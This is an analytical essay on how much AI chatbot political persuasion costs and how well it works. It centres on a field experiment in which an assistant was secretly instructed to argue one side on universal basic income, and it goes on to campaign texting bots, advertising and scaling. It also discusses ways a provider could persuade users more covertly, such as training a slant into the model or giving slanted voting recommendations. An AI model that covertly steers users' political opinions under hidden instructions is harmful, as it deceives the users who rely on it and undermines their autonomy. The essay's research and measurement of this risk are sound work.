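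In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 people, fewer than one in a thousand, enrolled to use an assistant the researchers had built. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless people switched to Claude Sonnet 5. During the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. Those who already used a chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. Participants' average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

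The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- In the covert group (1,422 people), the assistant argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- In the control group (1,106 people), it had no such instruction.
- The remaining 632 people also used the unmodified assistant for eight weeks, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

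People chose their own topics, although they earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations. The model's hidden instruction was to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income, though it should have been an easy subject for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it relates to everyday money and work topics, which made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. To raise that share, the researchers gave all three groups an economics news story and a list of suggested economic topics, and it reached 60% by the end. They estimate that this would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks,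 so an ordinary assistant would have reached fewer people in the same time.

In the final survey, which 2,566 people answered, the covert group's opinions were 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale) closer to the assistant's side than everyone else's. The 95% interval just touches zero, and the result counts as statistically significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test in advance. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point toward the assistant's side, with an interval from 1.6 points away from it to 3.7 points toward it. The researchers detected no effect in seven earlier weekly surveys, and no sign of one building up.

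The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points in the hypothetical vote (interval 17 to 25). An open conversation on basic income had moved Prolific members more, by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Registered voters recruited by email may be harder to persuade than people who take surveys regularly, which would be another reason to apply a field discount.

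Nobody knows how long any of these effects lasted. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so the open conversation had no follow-up either. The nearest evidence is their side test on social media, where 60% of the effect remained after three weeks but only about a sixth after nine, when they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

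### Two bottlenecks

The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who used the chatbot for other things, such as recipes, and saw nothing about basic income in the eight weeks. This is the right figure for estimating a provider's costs, because a provider can't target only the people whose conversations will give it a chance to persuade them.

It doesn't show how well the argument worked on those who heard it. Comparing them with the rest of the covert group would be misleading, because chance didn't decide who gave the assistant an opening. The researchers instead estimated a *complier effect*, the average effect on people who heard the argument only because of the group they were in:

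**complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ increase in the share of people who heard the argument**

Being in the covert group raised that share by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% mainly because some mentions of basic income didn't argue for the assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067, or 0.068 with unrounded figures.

The division assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side, and that it didn't stop anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. The second assumption seems safe, because under 1% of people in the other groups heard such an argument. The first is less certain, and if the half-hearted mentions also changed opinions a little, the 0.068 is too high.

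People who heard the argument changed their opinions about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation, so rarity isn't the whole problem. The table separates the two bottlenecks, which correspond to the receiving and accepting steps described at the start. Its last two rows are hypothetical.

| | Share who heard the argument | Effect on them (standard deviations) | Average effect on everyone |
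|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Covert argument | 51% | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| Covert reach with the open conversation's strength | 51% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Covert strength with everyone reached | 100% | 0.068 | 0.068 |

Limited reach cuts the effect in half, and the weakness of the argument cuts it to a fifth. The argument is weaker partly because it is shorter. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. Timing also matters, because the survey measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had given the assistant an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the complier effect was 0.14, twice the overall figure. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and people weren't randomly assigned to have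 recent openings, but the result is consistent with the fading found in other experiments.

More frequent exposure to persuasion didn't visibly shift opinions further. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, and the top third's opinions moved no further. But the test was too imprecise to detect the roughly 0.03 standard deviations that the extra conversation would have added if every persuasive conversation worked equally well.

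One comparison suggests that exposure to the arguments may have mattered, though with effects this small the pattern could also be chance. The assistant could more easily slip in arguments for basic income than against it, and people who initially opposed it moved 0.057 standard deviations, while supporters moved 0.022. In the open conversation, where both sides were argued in full, opponents were harder to move than supporters.

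### What it would cost a provider

A shift of 1 percentage point means one net persuaded person for every 100 users. Over the eight weeks, 100 users had about 6,500 conversations, and the covert assistant mentioned basic income in about 220 of them. With open conversations, it took only five per net persuaded person. The statistical interval for the covert assistant runs from one net persuaded person per 27 users to none.

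The extra computing costs almost nothing, so the larger drawback is lost goodwill. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group rated the assistant 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale and 0.13 points more inclined to persuade them. They were also 0.13 points less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. The two groups reported nearly the same trust in the assistant.

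They didn't measurably use it less during the experiment, either. But the researchers were paying them to have ten conversations a week, so anyone who was mildly put off had a good reason to stay. In a commercial product, if one user in a hundred left because of the bias, the provider would lose a customer for every supporter it gained. Losing that customer would almost certainly cost more than the $1 of inference per person estimated in the previous section.

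This method would be hopeless for a campaign without its own users. If the campaign paid people at the researchers' rate of up to $32 each over eight weeks, it would spend as much as $3,200 per net persuaded person just to keep participants talking to the chatbot, even before any of the effect faded.

### How often politics comes up

A chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade when users raise politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a category that includes academic research and help with government services. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for.

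The answer depends heavily on what counts as political. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's usage data, classes about half a percent of American conversations with Claude as politics, about the same share as home furnishing. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms.

These shares rise as a vote approaches. The same outside analysis found that political conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations touched on politics on Election Day and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, ten times the September share. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity reached just over 1% of use in the weeks before the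 2024 presidential vote. The 2024 figure isn't directly comparable with those for 2026, because it covers several weeks and includes use through other companies' software.

| Period | What counts | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Late September 2026 | Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September 2026 | Requests for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |
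| Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

A typical user who had about eight conversations a week, as the covert group did, would discuss an election once in 24 weeks at the September rate. The same user would ask for a voting recommendation about once in 24 years. Real usage is less even, because a few people ask about politics very often and many never do. Claude's users may also differ from those of other chatbots.

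The surge on Election Day matters more for cost than the yearly average because it gives a provider the most chances to persuade users when changes in opinion need to last the shortest time.

### How people react to AI persuasion they know about

Campaigns that say they are using a chatbot face different obstacles from a company that hides its intentions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each person named an issue they cared about, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. The study randomly varied whether the campaign was said to use a person or an AI chatbot, and whether its stated aim was to inform or to persuade.

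On a seven-point scale, people rated contact by an AI chatbot as less acceptable than contact by a human, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also had a worse opinion of the organisation behind the chatbot, by 0.55 and 0.48 points. But they were no less willing to take part, as the difference was 0.02 points in one country and 0.03 in the other, well within the margin of error. People were slightly less willing when the aim was to persuade, by 0.23 points in Britain and by a less certain 0.18 in the United States.

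So a campaign that uses an AI might have just as many conversations and still damage its reputation, and it could easily miss the damage if it only counts conversations. But willingness to talk averaged below the midpoint of the scale in both countries, so it may not have had much room to fall. Participants were also only asked about an imaginary conversation, which is very different from having one. British participants who usually avoid talking about politics were relatively more open to the chatbot than others, so chatbots might reach some people whom canvassers can't.

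Persuasion also works less well when people are warned about it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a model that would argue against their view, some participants read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the model would argue for had no detectable further effect, and general trust in AI didn't fall significantly.

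The size of the reduction depends on how one averages across topics. In scale points, the warning removed about 2 of the 8.4 points by which unwarned participants moved, which is closer to a quarter than a half. Some of those 8.4 points may be regression to the mean rather than persuasion, because the model nearly always argued against people's starting views. Removing about half of the effect would roughly double the cost of an immediate shift, while removing a quarter would raise it by a third. Neither experiment followed up with participants to test whether the warning affected how much of the shift lasted.

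Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 that language models also persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased. Such suspicion may have made the covert assistant less persuasive, because its users had read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, a notice that customers of an ordinary chatbot don't get.

### Could a determined company do better?

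In September 2026, Felix Simon urged readers of the newsletter *Transformer* not to panic yet about AI persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite his article for the point that everyday use may offer few opportunities to persuade. Their experiment supports this point, but only for one restrained instruction on one issue. A company could try harder to persuade users in several ways.

It could tell its assistant to raise the subject more often and argue more forcefully, but users would probably notice. People rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat on intent to persuade, compared with 0.13 for the covert assistant. These rough figures suggest that people noticed the two about equally, relative to how far each moved opinion. Users may also find forceful replies less pleasant. The researchers took 437 opening messages from the covert group, generated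 a reply to each under the openly persuasive instruction, and scored both versions with a model trained to predict what users prefer. The covert version scored higher 67% of the time.

A company could also train a slant into the model instead of adding an instruction. In the British experiments described earlier, persuasion-specific training raised the effect of open models by about a third. The same improvement here would raise the effect from 0.034 to 0.045 standard deviations. A general left-wing or right-wing slant might achieve more, because it would be relevant to many more conversations than a single policy is. Outsiders could also detect it more easily, by asking the model the same questions every week and looking for changes. No comparable field experiment has tested such a slant, and this is the largest gap in the argument that there is little to worry about.

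Long familiarity with an assistant might also make it more persuasive. The participants had used theirs for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, while many people have relied on theirs for years and let it store details about their jobs, families and worries. Velez and colleagues expected such personalisation to increase trust and perhaps persuasion, citing among others a long-term study of personalised models by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues. In their data, the opinions of people who trusted the assistant moved 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for people who didn't, but chance could easily explain the difference. Even the higher figure is only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

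People who ask a chatbot how to vote are harder to dismiss, because they bring up the subject and want an answer, which removes much of both bottlenecks. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some voters in the midterms used AI to research their ballots and even choose candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter who photographed a ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, then linked to voter guides when she asked for well-regarded progressive groups.

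Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be politically engaged, and Zaller argues that such people are the hardest to persuade. Their expectation is plausible for a presidential race but less convincing for judicial elections and ballot measures, where even engaged voters often know nothing about the choices. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in these contests.

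Suppose, for illustration, that Americans have 100 million chatbot conversations in a week. At the September rate, 10,000 of them would include a request for a voting recommendation. If a slanted answer worked as well as the open conversation about basic income, 2,100 people would change sides, spread across every contest in the country, and the provider would pay nothing to find them.

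## What do real campaigns pay to reach and move voters?

Campaigns pay a few cents to put a message in front of a voter, and probably a few dollars to get a voter to talk with a chatbot. Nobody reliably knows how much they pay to change a vote, because campaigns rarely measure it. Field experiments suggest that a typical contact in an American general election changes almost nobody's choice of candidate, so changing a vote may cost far more than the $48 to $100 estimated earlier. Researchers know much better what it costs to get one more supporter to the polls.

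### A million texts in Wisconsin

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI agent to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 responded.

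A startup called Convos supplied the agent. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a campaign gives Convos its candidate's biography, policies and events, and the agent uses this material to answer anyone who replies to an opening text. In Wisconsin, an opening text introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record.

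Deseret News (2026) also gives a figure of more than 10,000 but calls them conversations rather than responses. Someone who texts back only to ask for the messages to stop has responded without having a conversation.

If all 10,000 were conversations, the group texted about 110 people for each one. Neither news report includes what the group paid. At a total cost of about 3.3 cents per person texted, texting would match the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid through Meta advertisements.

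The table shows the result at three invented prices. Nobody measured the agent's effect on opinion, so the effects are those from Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, 13 percentage points on the same day and 5 after five weeks. The last column also applies a field discount of 14%, the median expert guess for video advertisements.

| Assumed cost per person texted | Total bill | Cost per conversation | Cost per net persuaded person, same day | After five weeks | After five weeks, with field discount |
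|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¢ | $22,000 | $2.20 | $17 | $44 | $314 |
| 4¢ | $44,000 | $4.40 | $34 | $88 | $629 |
| 8¢ | $88,000 | $8.80 | $68 | $176 | $1,257 |

The conversations took place within about three weeks of the election, so the right horizon falls between the same-day and five-week columns. The choice of horizon changes the cost by a factor of less than three, while the field discount changes it by a factor of seven. Knowing the effect would therefore narrow the cost estimate more than knowing exactly what the group spent.

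The borrowed effect may also be too large for text messages. Vector Political, another AI texting firm, told NPR that 10 to 20% of people who respond go on to engage in ten or more texts (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026). About half of the paid participants in the immigration experiment got roughly that far. If short exchanges persuade less than long ones, the average Wisconsin conversation probably moved people less than the average conversation in the experiment.

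The calculation also leaves out the 1.09 million people who received a text and didn't answer. At 5 percentage points, 10,000 conversations yield 500 net persuaded people. If the opening text alone won over one in 2,000 of those who didn't answer, it would add 545 more and halve the cost per person persuaded. If it instead irritated one in 2,000 into supporting the other candidate, it would cancel everything the conversations had achieved. An effect that small is almost impossible to detect. Even if the group texted a random half of its 1.1 million people and could observe how everybody voted, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.2 percentage points between the halves, four times the 0.045 points that the conversations would have added.

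Taylor won by about 20 points, a margin too large for 500 votes to explain, so the result doesn't show whether the texts worked. WisPolitics' *Taylor outspends Lazar 15-1 in court race* (2026) reports that Taylor and allied groups had spent more than $5.6 million by late March, against $373,775 for Maria Lazar's side. At 4 cents per person, the AI texts would have cost less than 1% of the larger sum.

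### AI texting in the midterms

NPR had difficulty finding out how many campaigns were using AI to text voters in 2026. Convos worked on 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for over 100 in 2026 and had about half that many by July. Vendors say their clients don't like to disclose that they use AI, partly to protect a trade secret and partly because they don't know how voters will react. People in the industry told NPR that Republicans were adopting the tools faster than Democrats.

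Democrats also text voters with chatbots, sometimes reluctantly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" and wants to restrict new data centres. His campaign used chatbots anyway, hoping to make more people feel listened to.

Political consultants still value AI more for office work than for writing campaign messages. In a 2026 member survey by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2026), 38% named drafting proposals and internal documents among the most valuable ways AI had helped their work, and 37% named summarising research and news. Only 20% chose writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals, down from 26% the year before.

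Vector Political's figures suggest that Wisconsin's low take-up wasn't a fluke. The firm sent 2.5 million texts in the first half of 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or one for every 83 to 125 texts. It also says that 5 to 10% of people respond, which would mean 125,000 to 250,000 respondents if every text went to a different person. The conversation count may be lower because the firm counts only longer exchanges. If 10 to 20% of those respondents reached ten texts, there would be 12,500 to 50,000 such exchanges, which is consistent with the firm's count.

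Vendors tend to make replies sound more common than they are. In *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, argues that texting 100,000 people is easy and handling "the 20,000 replies" is hard. At the rate his own company achieved in Wisconsin, 100,000 texts would bring about 900 replies. Missey also wants campaigns to judge their outreach by engagement and the quality of conversations rather than by reach. Those measures are better than counting texts sent, but a voter can have a long, pleasant conversation with a chatbot without changing their vote.

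Door knocks and phone calls produce far more conversations per attempt than texts do. During Wisconsin's 2023 Supreme Court election, a progressive coalition led by America Votes (2023) knocked on 535,000 doors and made 678,000 phone calls, which led to more than 136,000 conversations. That is one for every nine attempts, compared with one for every 110 texts. Whether those conversations are also cheaper depends on wages. If a text costs 4 cents, a knock or call has to cost less than 49 cents to produce a cheaper conversation. At $15 an hour, 49 cents pays for just under two minutes of work, including the walk to the door, the wait and any conversation. Paid canvassers can't work that fast, but volunteers can compete with texting on price. Even volunteers can't go everywhere, which *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives as a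 reason to test chatbots on social media.

Besides persuasion, a campaign gets information about voters for its money. The agents record which subjects voters raise, and Convos passes on the most common questions and frustrations to its clients. A campaign that would otherwise have paid for polling could reasonably count part of the texting bill as research spending. The replies are a poor substitute for a poll, though, since about 99% of the people texted in Wisconsin never answered.

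Some of the strongest sceptics run conventional texting companies, so they have a business interest, as do the enthusiasts. Josh Justice, who heads the texting company Peerly, told NPR that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, though disclosing it makes it a lot better. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worries that voters could provoke a chatbot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. North Dakota and California already require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant.

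Disclosure may not reduce the number of conversations. Missey says some people are more willing to reply when they know they are texting with an AI, and the surveys by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described earlier found no drop in willingness. Fatigue with political texts looks like a bigger obstacle. One voter in Ohio told NPR she received up to five a day, and Apple's phones can now filter such messages out of the main inbox. As more campaigns adopt AI texting, each may therefore need more than 110 texts to start a conversation.

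### What conventional campaigning does to votes

A chatbot campaign competes with canvassing, advertising and mail. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the analysis of 49 field experiments mentioned earlier, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman conclude that the best estimate of these methods' effect on people's choice of candidate is zero.

They found two rare exceptions. Some campaigns persuaded people when the opponent held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in identifying voters who might change their minds. Others had an effect months before the election, if researchers measured it immediately, but it faded before anybody voted. Contact worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label.

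If the average effect is zero, the cost per changed vote can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. Some campaigns may still change votes. Individual experiments have margins of error and could easily miss a true effect of one vote per thousand contacts. At a hypothetical $3 per contact, an effect that small would cost $3,000 per vote.

The Wisconsin race was nonpartisan, so its ballots carried no party labels. According to Defend Our Courts, less than two months before the vote, most residents still hadn't chosen a candidate. Persuasion was therefore more likely to work there than in most races, so the results are a poor guide to what the same texts would achieve in a race for Congress.

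Television advertising seems to move some votes. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, 2022) compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, which saw different amounts of advertising, in elections from 2000 to 2018. Advertising had much larger effects in elections for offices such as state treasurer than in presidential ones, and it worked mainly by persuading people rather than by bringing more supporters to the polls. The effect depended on how many more advertisements a candidate aired than the opponent. A campaign that spends a million dollars to match its rival's million may therefore do no better than if neither had advertised, though it might have lost votes if only its rival had.

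In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the presidential election. The study included about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. The researchers detected no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or several other outcomes. We can't calculate one campaign's cost per vote from this result, because they removed both sides' advertisements together, and Biden's and Trump's advertisements may have cancelled each other out. However, much of the money wasn't spent on persuasion, since most presidential advertisements went to the parties' own supporters and many asked for donations.

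Campaigns do measure persuasion when they test advertisements on survey participants before buying airtime. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 such tests, in which 51 campaigns tried out 617 advertisements on more than half a million people in 2018 and 2020. Some advertisements persuaded more than others, by small but useful amounts, and common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited help in predicting which ones would.

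Testing is therefore worth paying for if the campaign is big enough. Suppose persuading one person costs $100, and a $20,000 test finds an advertisement that works 20% better than the one the campaign would have picked. (These numbers are invented.) A campaign with $1 million of airtime then persuades 12,000 people instead of 10,000, and its cost per person falls to $85, including the test. A campaign with $50,000 of airtime persuades 600 instead of 500, but its cost per person rises to $117. AI makes it cheaper to produce advertisements to test. Deseret News describes wholly AI-generated advertisements from both sides of the Republican Senate primary in Texas. But somebody still has to recruit participants to rate the advertisements being tested.

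### An extra voter and a changed opinion

The $31 per vote quoted earlier for door-to-door canvassing is the cost of getting one more person to the polls, while Chen and colleagues' $74 is the cost of a changed opinion. Because the two figures measure different things, they don't show that turnout costs less than half as much as persuasion. Converting them to the same unit can reverse which one is lower.

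A useful common unit is a *vote of margin*, a one-vote improvement in a candidate's lead. An extra voter adds one if they support the candidate and subtracts one if they support the opponent. If a share *s* of the extra voters are supporters, then:

**cost per vote of margin from turnout = cost per extra voter ÷ (2s − 1)**

If a turnout drive spends $31 per extra voter, each net vote costs $39 when 90% of those voters are supporters, $78 when 70% are, and $310 when 55% are. A drive among undecided voters who split evenly would gain no net votes, however much it spent.

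Somebody who switches from the opponent improves the lead by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. They have to turn up, though, so with a probability of voting *t*:

**cost per vote of margin from persuasion = cost per switched voter ÷ (2t)**

If 60% of the persuaded people vote, $74 per switched voter works out to $62 per vote of margin, because each switched vote moves the margin by two. Someone who would otherwise have left that contest blank moves it by only one, so the cost is $123. Both figures assume that every changed opinion also changes a vote. If only one in ten does, the costs are $617 and $1,233.

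Text messages can produce extra voters cheaply. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports on an experiment by Katherine Haenschen and colleagues with about 7.1 million people before the 2018 midterms. Ordinary text messages, with no chatbot involved, raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or one extra voter for every 400 people texted. At an assumed 4 cents per person, that's $16 per extra voter, about half the price of canvassing. The effective messages mentioned Election Day and applied some social pressure. Messages that only encouraged early voting got people who would have voted anyway to vote sooner.

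If Defend Our Courts' opening texts had worked as well, they would have brought out 2,750 extra voters, more than five times the 500 people the conversations might have persuaded. But the group had chosen its recipients because they were undecided, so some of the extra voters might have opposed Taylor. If 55% had backed Taylor, Taylor's margin would have grown by 275 votes.

J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* describes a test, during a 2006 Texas primary, of recorded phone calls in which a popular governor endorsed a judge. Because ballots are secret, the researchers measured vote choice by randomising whole precincts, calling every targeted household in half of them and nobody in the rest, and comparing the official results. In other precincts they randomised individual households to measure turnout. The calls cost about 5 cents each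 and reached 85% of the people they targeted, but had no significant effect on turnout or on the judge's lead. At that price, the calls would match canvassing's cost per vote if one in 620 produced an extra vote, so a campaign might reasonably keep making them despite this result.

Digital advertising looks much more expensive in the one large experiment with a published budget. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Minali Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated an $8.9 million programme of advertisements against Donald Trump that ran for eight months in 2020 in five closely contested states. Turnout didn't change detectably overall. It rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, with wide margins of error.

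If the two groups were equally large and voted the way they leaned, the programme gained 0.35 votes of margin per hundred people. It spent at least $4.45 per person, so each vote of margin cost at least about $1,270. The true cost could be lower, because this estimate leaves out people who would have voted anyway but changed sides, and changing their votes was the programme's main aim. The estimate is about forty times the cost of gaining an extra voter through canvassing, but it comes from a presidential race, where votes are hardest to move.

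### Billions of dollars

AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, projected in 2025 that American campaigns and outside groups would spend $10.8 billion on advertising in the 2025–26 election cycle, a record for a midterm.

This total implies that the average campaign dollar persuades far fewer people than Chen and colleagues' estimate of $100 per persuaded voter for video would suggest. At that rate, $10.8 billion would persuade 108 million people, nearly as many as voted in the 2022 midterms. Some of the money goes to raising donations or turnout, and the two parties undo much of each other's work, but it's still hard to believe that each side wins over tens of millions of people who would otherwise have disagreed with it. Part of the reason for the gap is that each further advertisement reaches people who have already seen many.

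Chatbots at $74 would do just as badly on the same test, but nobody has spent enough on them to run it. At 4 cents per person texted, a hundred campaigns the size of the one in Wisconsin would cost $4.4 million, or 0.04% of the projected advertising total.

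## How does the cost change as a campaign grows?

The average cost of a lasting shift in opinion probably falls at first, as a campaign spreads its fixed costs over more conversations, then rises as willing and persuadable people get harder to find. Nobody has measured a chatbot campaign large enough to show at what size the average cost starts to rise. The best available substitute is Chen and colleagues' rough estimates of the most people a campaign could persuade. At the rates they observed, advertising a chatbot on Meta to half of all American adults would persuade about 57,000 people.

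### Why the next shift costs more

The people who most want to talk to a chatbot respond to the first advertisement. Those who scrolled past it are less interested on average, so showing it to them again brings fewer conversations for the same money.

A campaign can get some of them to talk by paying them. In the Meta tests described earlier, a $1 reward roughly tripled take-up. But a campaign that raises its reward also has to pay the higher amount to people who would have talked for less. Suppose 1,000 people will talk for $1 and 1,300 will talk for $2 (invented numbers). Raising the reward increases the bill from $1,000 to $2,600, so each of the 300 extra conversations costs $5.33 in rewards.

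A campaign also runs out of persuadable people. Suppose 60 out of 100 people don't hold the advocated position, and a conversation wins over 13 of them, leaving 47. A second conversation that persuades the same share of those 47 would win over only about 10, and probably fewer, because the first 13 were presumably the easiest to persuade.

Some campaigns don't start with the people who are easiest to persuade. Allcott and colleagues, who removed political ads from people's feeds before the 2020 election, found that undecided voters had been seeing fewer of these ads than decided voters. A campaign that starts with its own supporters could reach more persuadable people as it grows.

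Advertising prices also rise with demand. Chen and colleagues note that they tend to rise before a major election, when several campaigns want the same space. Chicago Booth's *Why the Power of TV Advertising Has Been Overstated* reports that political campaigns spent more than $4 billion on American television in 2016 and drove up the cost of advertising. Commercial advertising hardly shrank overall, and most of the small decline was in a few local markets in closely contested states. If ad space is scarce only in those markets, a campaign may pay much the same price when it grows by adding states, but more when it grows within a swing state, where it has to bid against other advertisers.

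We don't know how steeply costs rise as a chatbot campaign grows. The study of neighbouring television markets described in the previous section found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high volumes of advertising. Returns may diminish sooner for chatbots, because people have to volunteer to talk to them, which television advertising doesn't require.

### Fixed costs and learning

By contrast, spreading fixed costs over more conversations lowers the average cost of each one. The table uses the earlier example of a campaign with $50,000 of fixed costs and a lasting effect of 5 percentage points. It also assumes, for illustration, that conversations get steadily more expensive, with the first costing $3.68 and the 500,000th costing twice as much.

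| Conversations so far | Average cost per lasting shift | Marginal cost per lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,074 | $74 |
| 10,000 | $174 | $75 |
| 100,000 | $91 | $88 |
| 500,000 | $112 | $147 |
| 1,000,000 | $148 | $221 |

The average cost per shift is lowest at about 117,000 conversations, where it equals the marginal cost. Up to that point, the campaign looks more efficient as it grows, even though each new shift costs slightly more than the one before. At a million conversations, the average is $148, but the latest shifts cost $221 each.

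(Strictly, the very first lasting shift is the most expensive, because the campaign has to pay its $50,000 before it can have any. The thousandth costs more than the first only once that money is spent.)

Large campaigns also gain more from learning which messages work. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), summarising the analysis of 146 advertising experiments mentioned earlier, reports that testing can compound the influence of money in elections, because the gains go mainly to campaigns that can afford to run the winning advertisements widely. A chatbot campaign could learn from its own conversations in the same way, but only if it measures opinions afterwards. The gains will eventually shrink, because each new round of testing has to beat the best message found so far.

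### How many people can a chatbot campaign reach?

Chen and colleagues multiplied the size of each audience by the share who would talk or watch and by the lasting effect. The costs in the last column assume that prices stay the same as the campaign buys more, which is generous for the reasons above.

| Method | People reached | Conversations or viewers | Net persuaded people | Cost at constant prices |
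|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Prolific | 110,000 | 110,000 | 5,500 | $0.26 million |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 reward | 130 million | 1.1 million | 57,000 | $4.2 million |
| Video, a month on YouTube, 1% of effect survives | 42 million | 42 million | 21,000 | $2.1 million |
| Video, a month on YouTube, 14% survives | 42 million | 42 million | 294,000 | $2.1 million |

The Prolific figure is based on the assumption that every active American user takes part. The Meta figure is extrapolated from 73 conversations of at least two statements, among 8,253 people who saw the advertisement. Because of chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 45,000 to 72,000. The researchers say the Meta figure may be an upper bound, because a university ran the advertisements and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

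The paper's own assumptions only weakly support its conclusion that video is much easier to scale. With the 1% discount it uses, a month of YouTube advertising persuades fewer than half as many people as the Meta campaign. Video persuades far more people only with the experts' median discount, which also makes it far cheaper per person.

No single discount supports both of their conclusions. Chatbots are cheaper than video only if video keeps less than about 1.4% to 2.1% of its survey effect, depending on how the campaign recruits people. The YouTube total exceeds the Meta total only if video keeps more than 2.7%. So on these figures, if chatbots are cheaper than video, they can also persuade more people.

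The audiences aren't quite comparable, however, because the YouTube figure covers one month and the Meta figure has no time limit. If a longer video campaign also reached 130 million people, it would persuade 65,000 of them even with the 1% discount, slightly more than the chatbot. Video is also safer, because advertisers already buy tens of millions of views and nobody has tried to buy a million political conversations.

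Better models raise these ceilings only by increasing the effect of each conversation. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, newer models persuaded one and a half times as many people on tuition as a video did. If the lasting effect grew by half, the Meta ceiling would rise from 57,000 to about 86,000. To reach 294,000, each conversation would have to leave a shift of 26 percentage points after five weeks, twice what the original chatbot achieved on the day, so it would be easier to get more people to talk.

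The companies that run popular chatbots have a much larger audience, so even a tiny effect can matter. The leading ones already had an estimated 121 million daily users between them in March 2025. If the 1-point shift from the eight-week covert experiment held for all those users, it would amount to 1.2 million people, twenty times the Meta ceiling. However, that experiment couldn't rule out an effect of zero, and no single company has all of those users.

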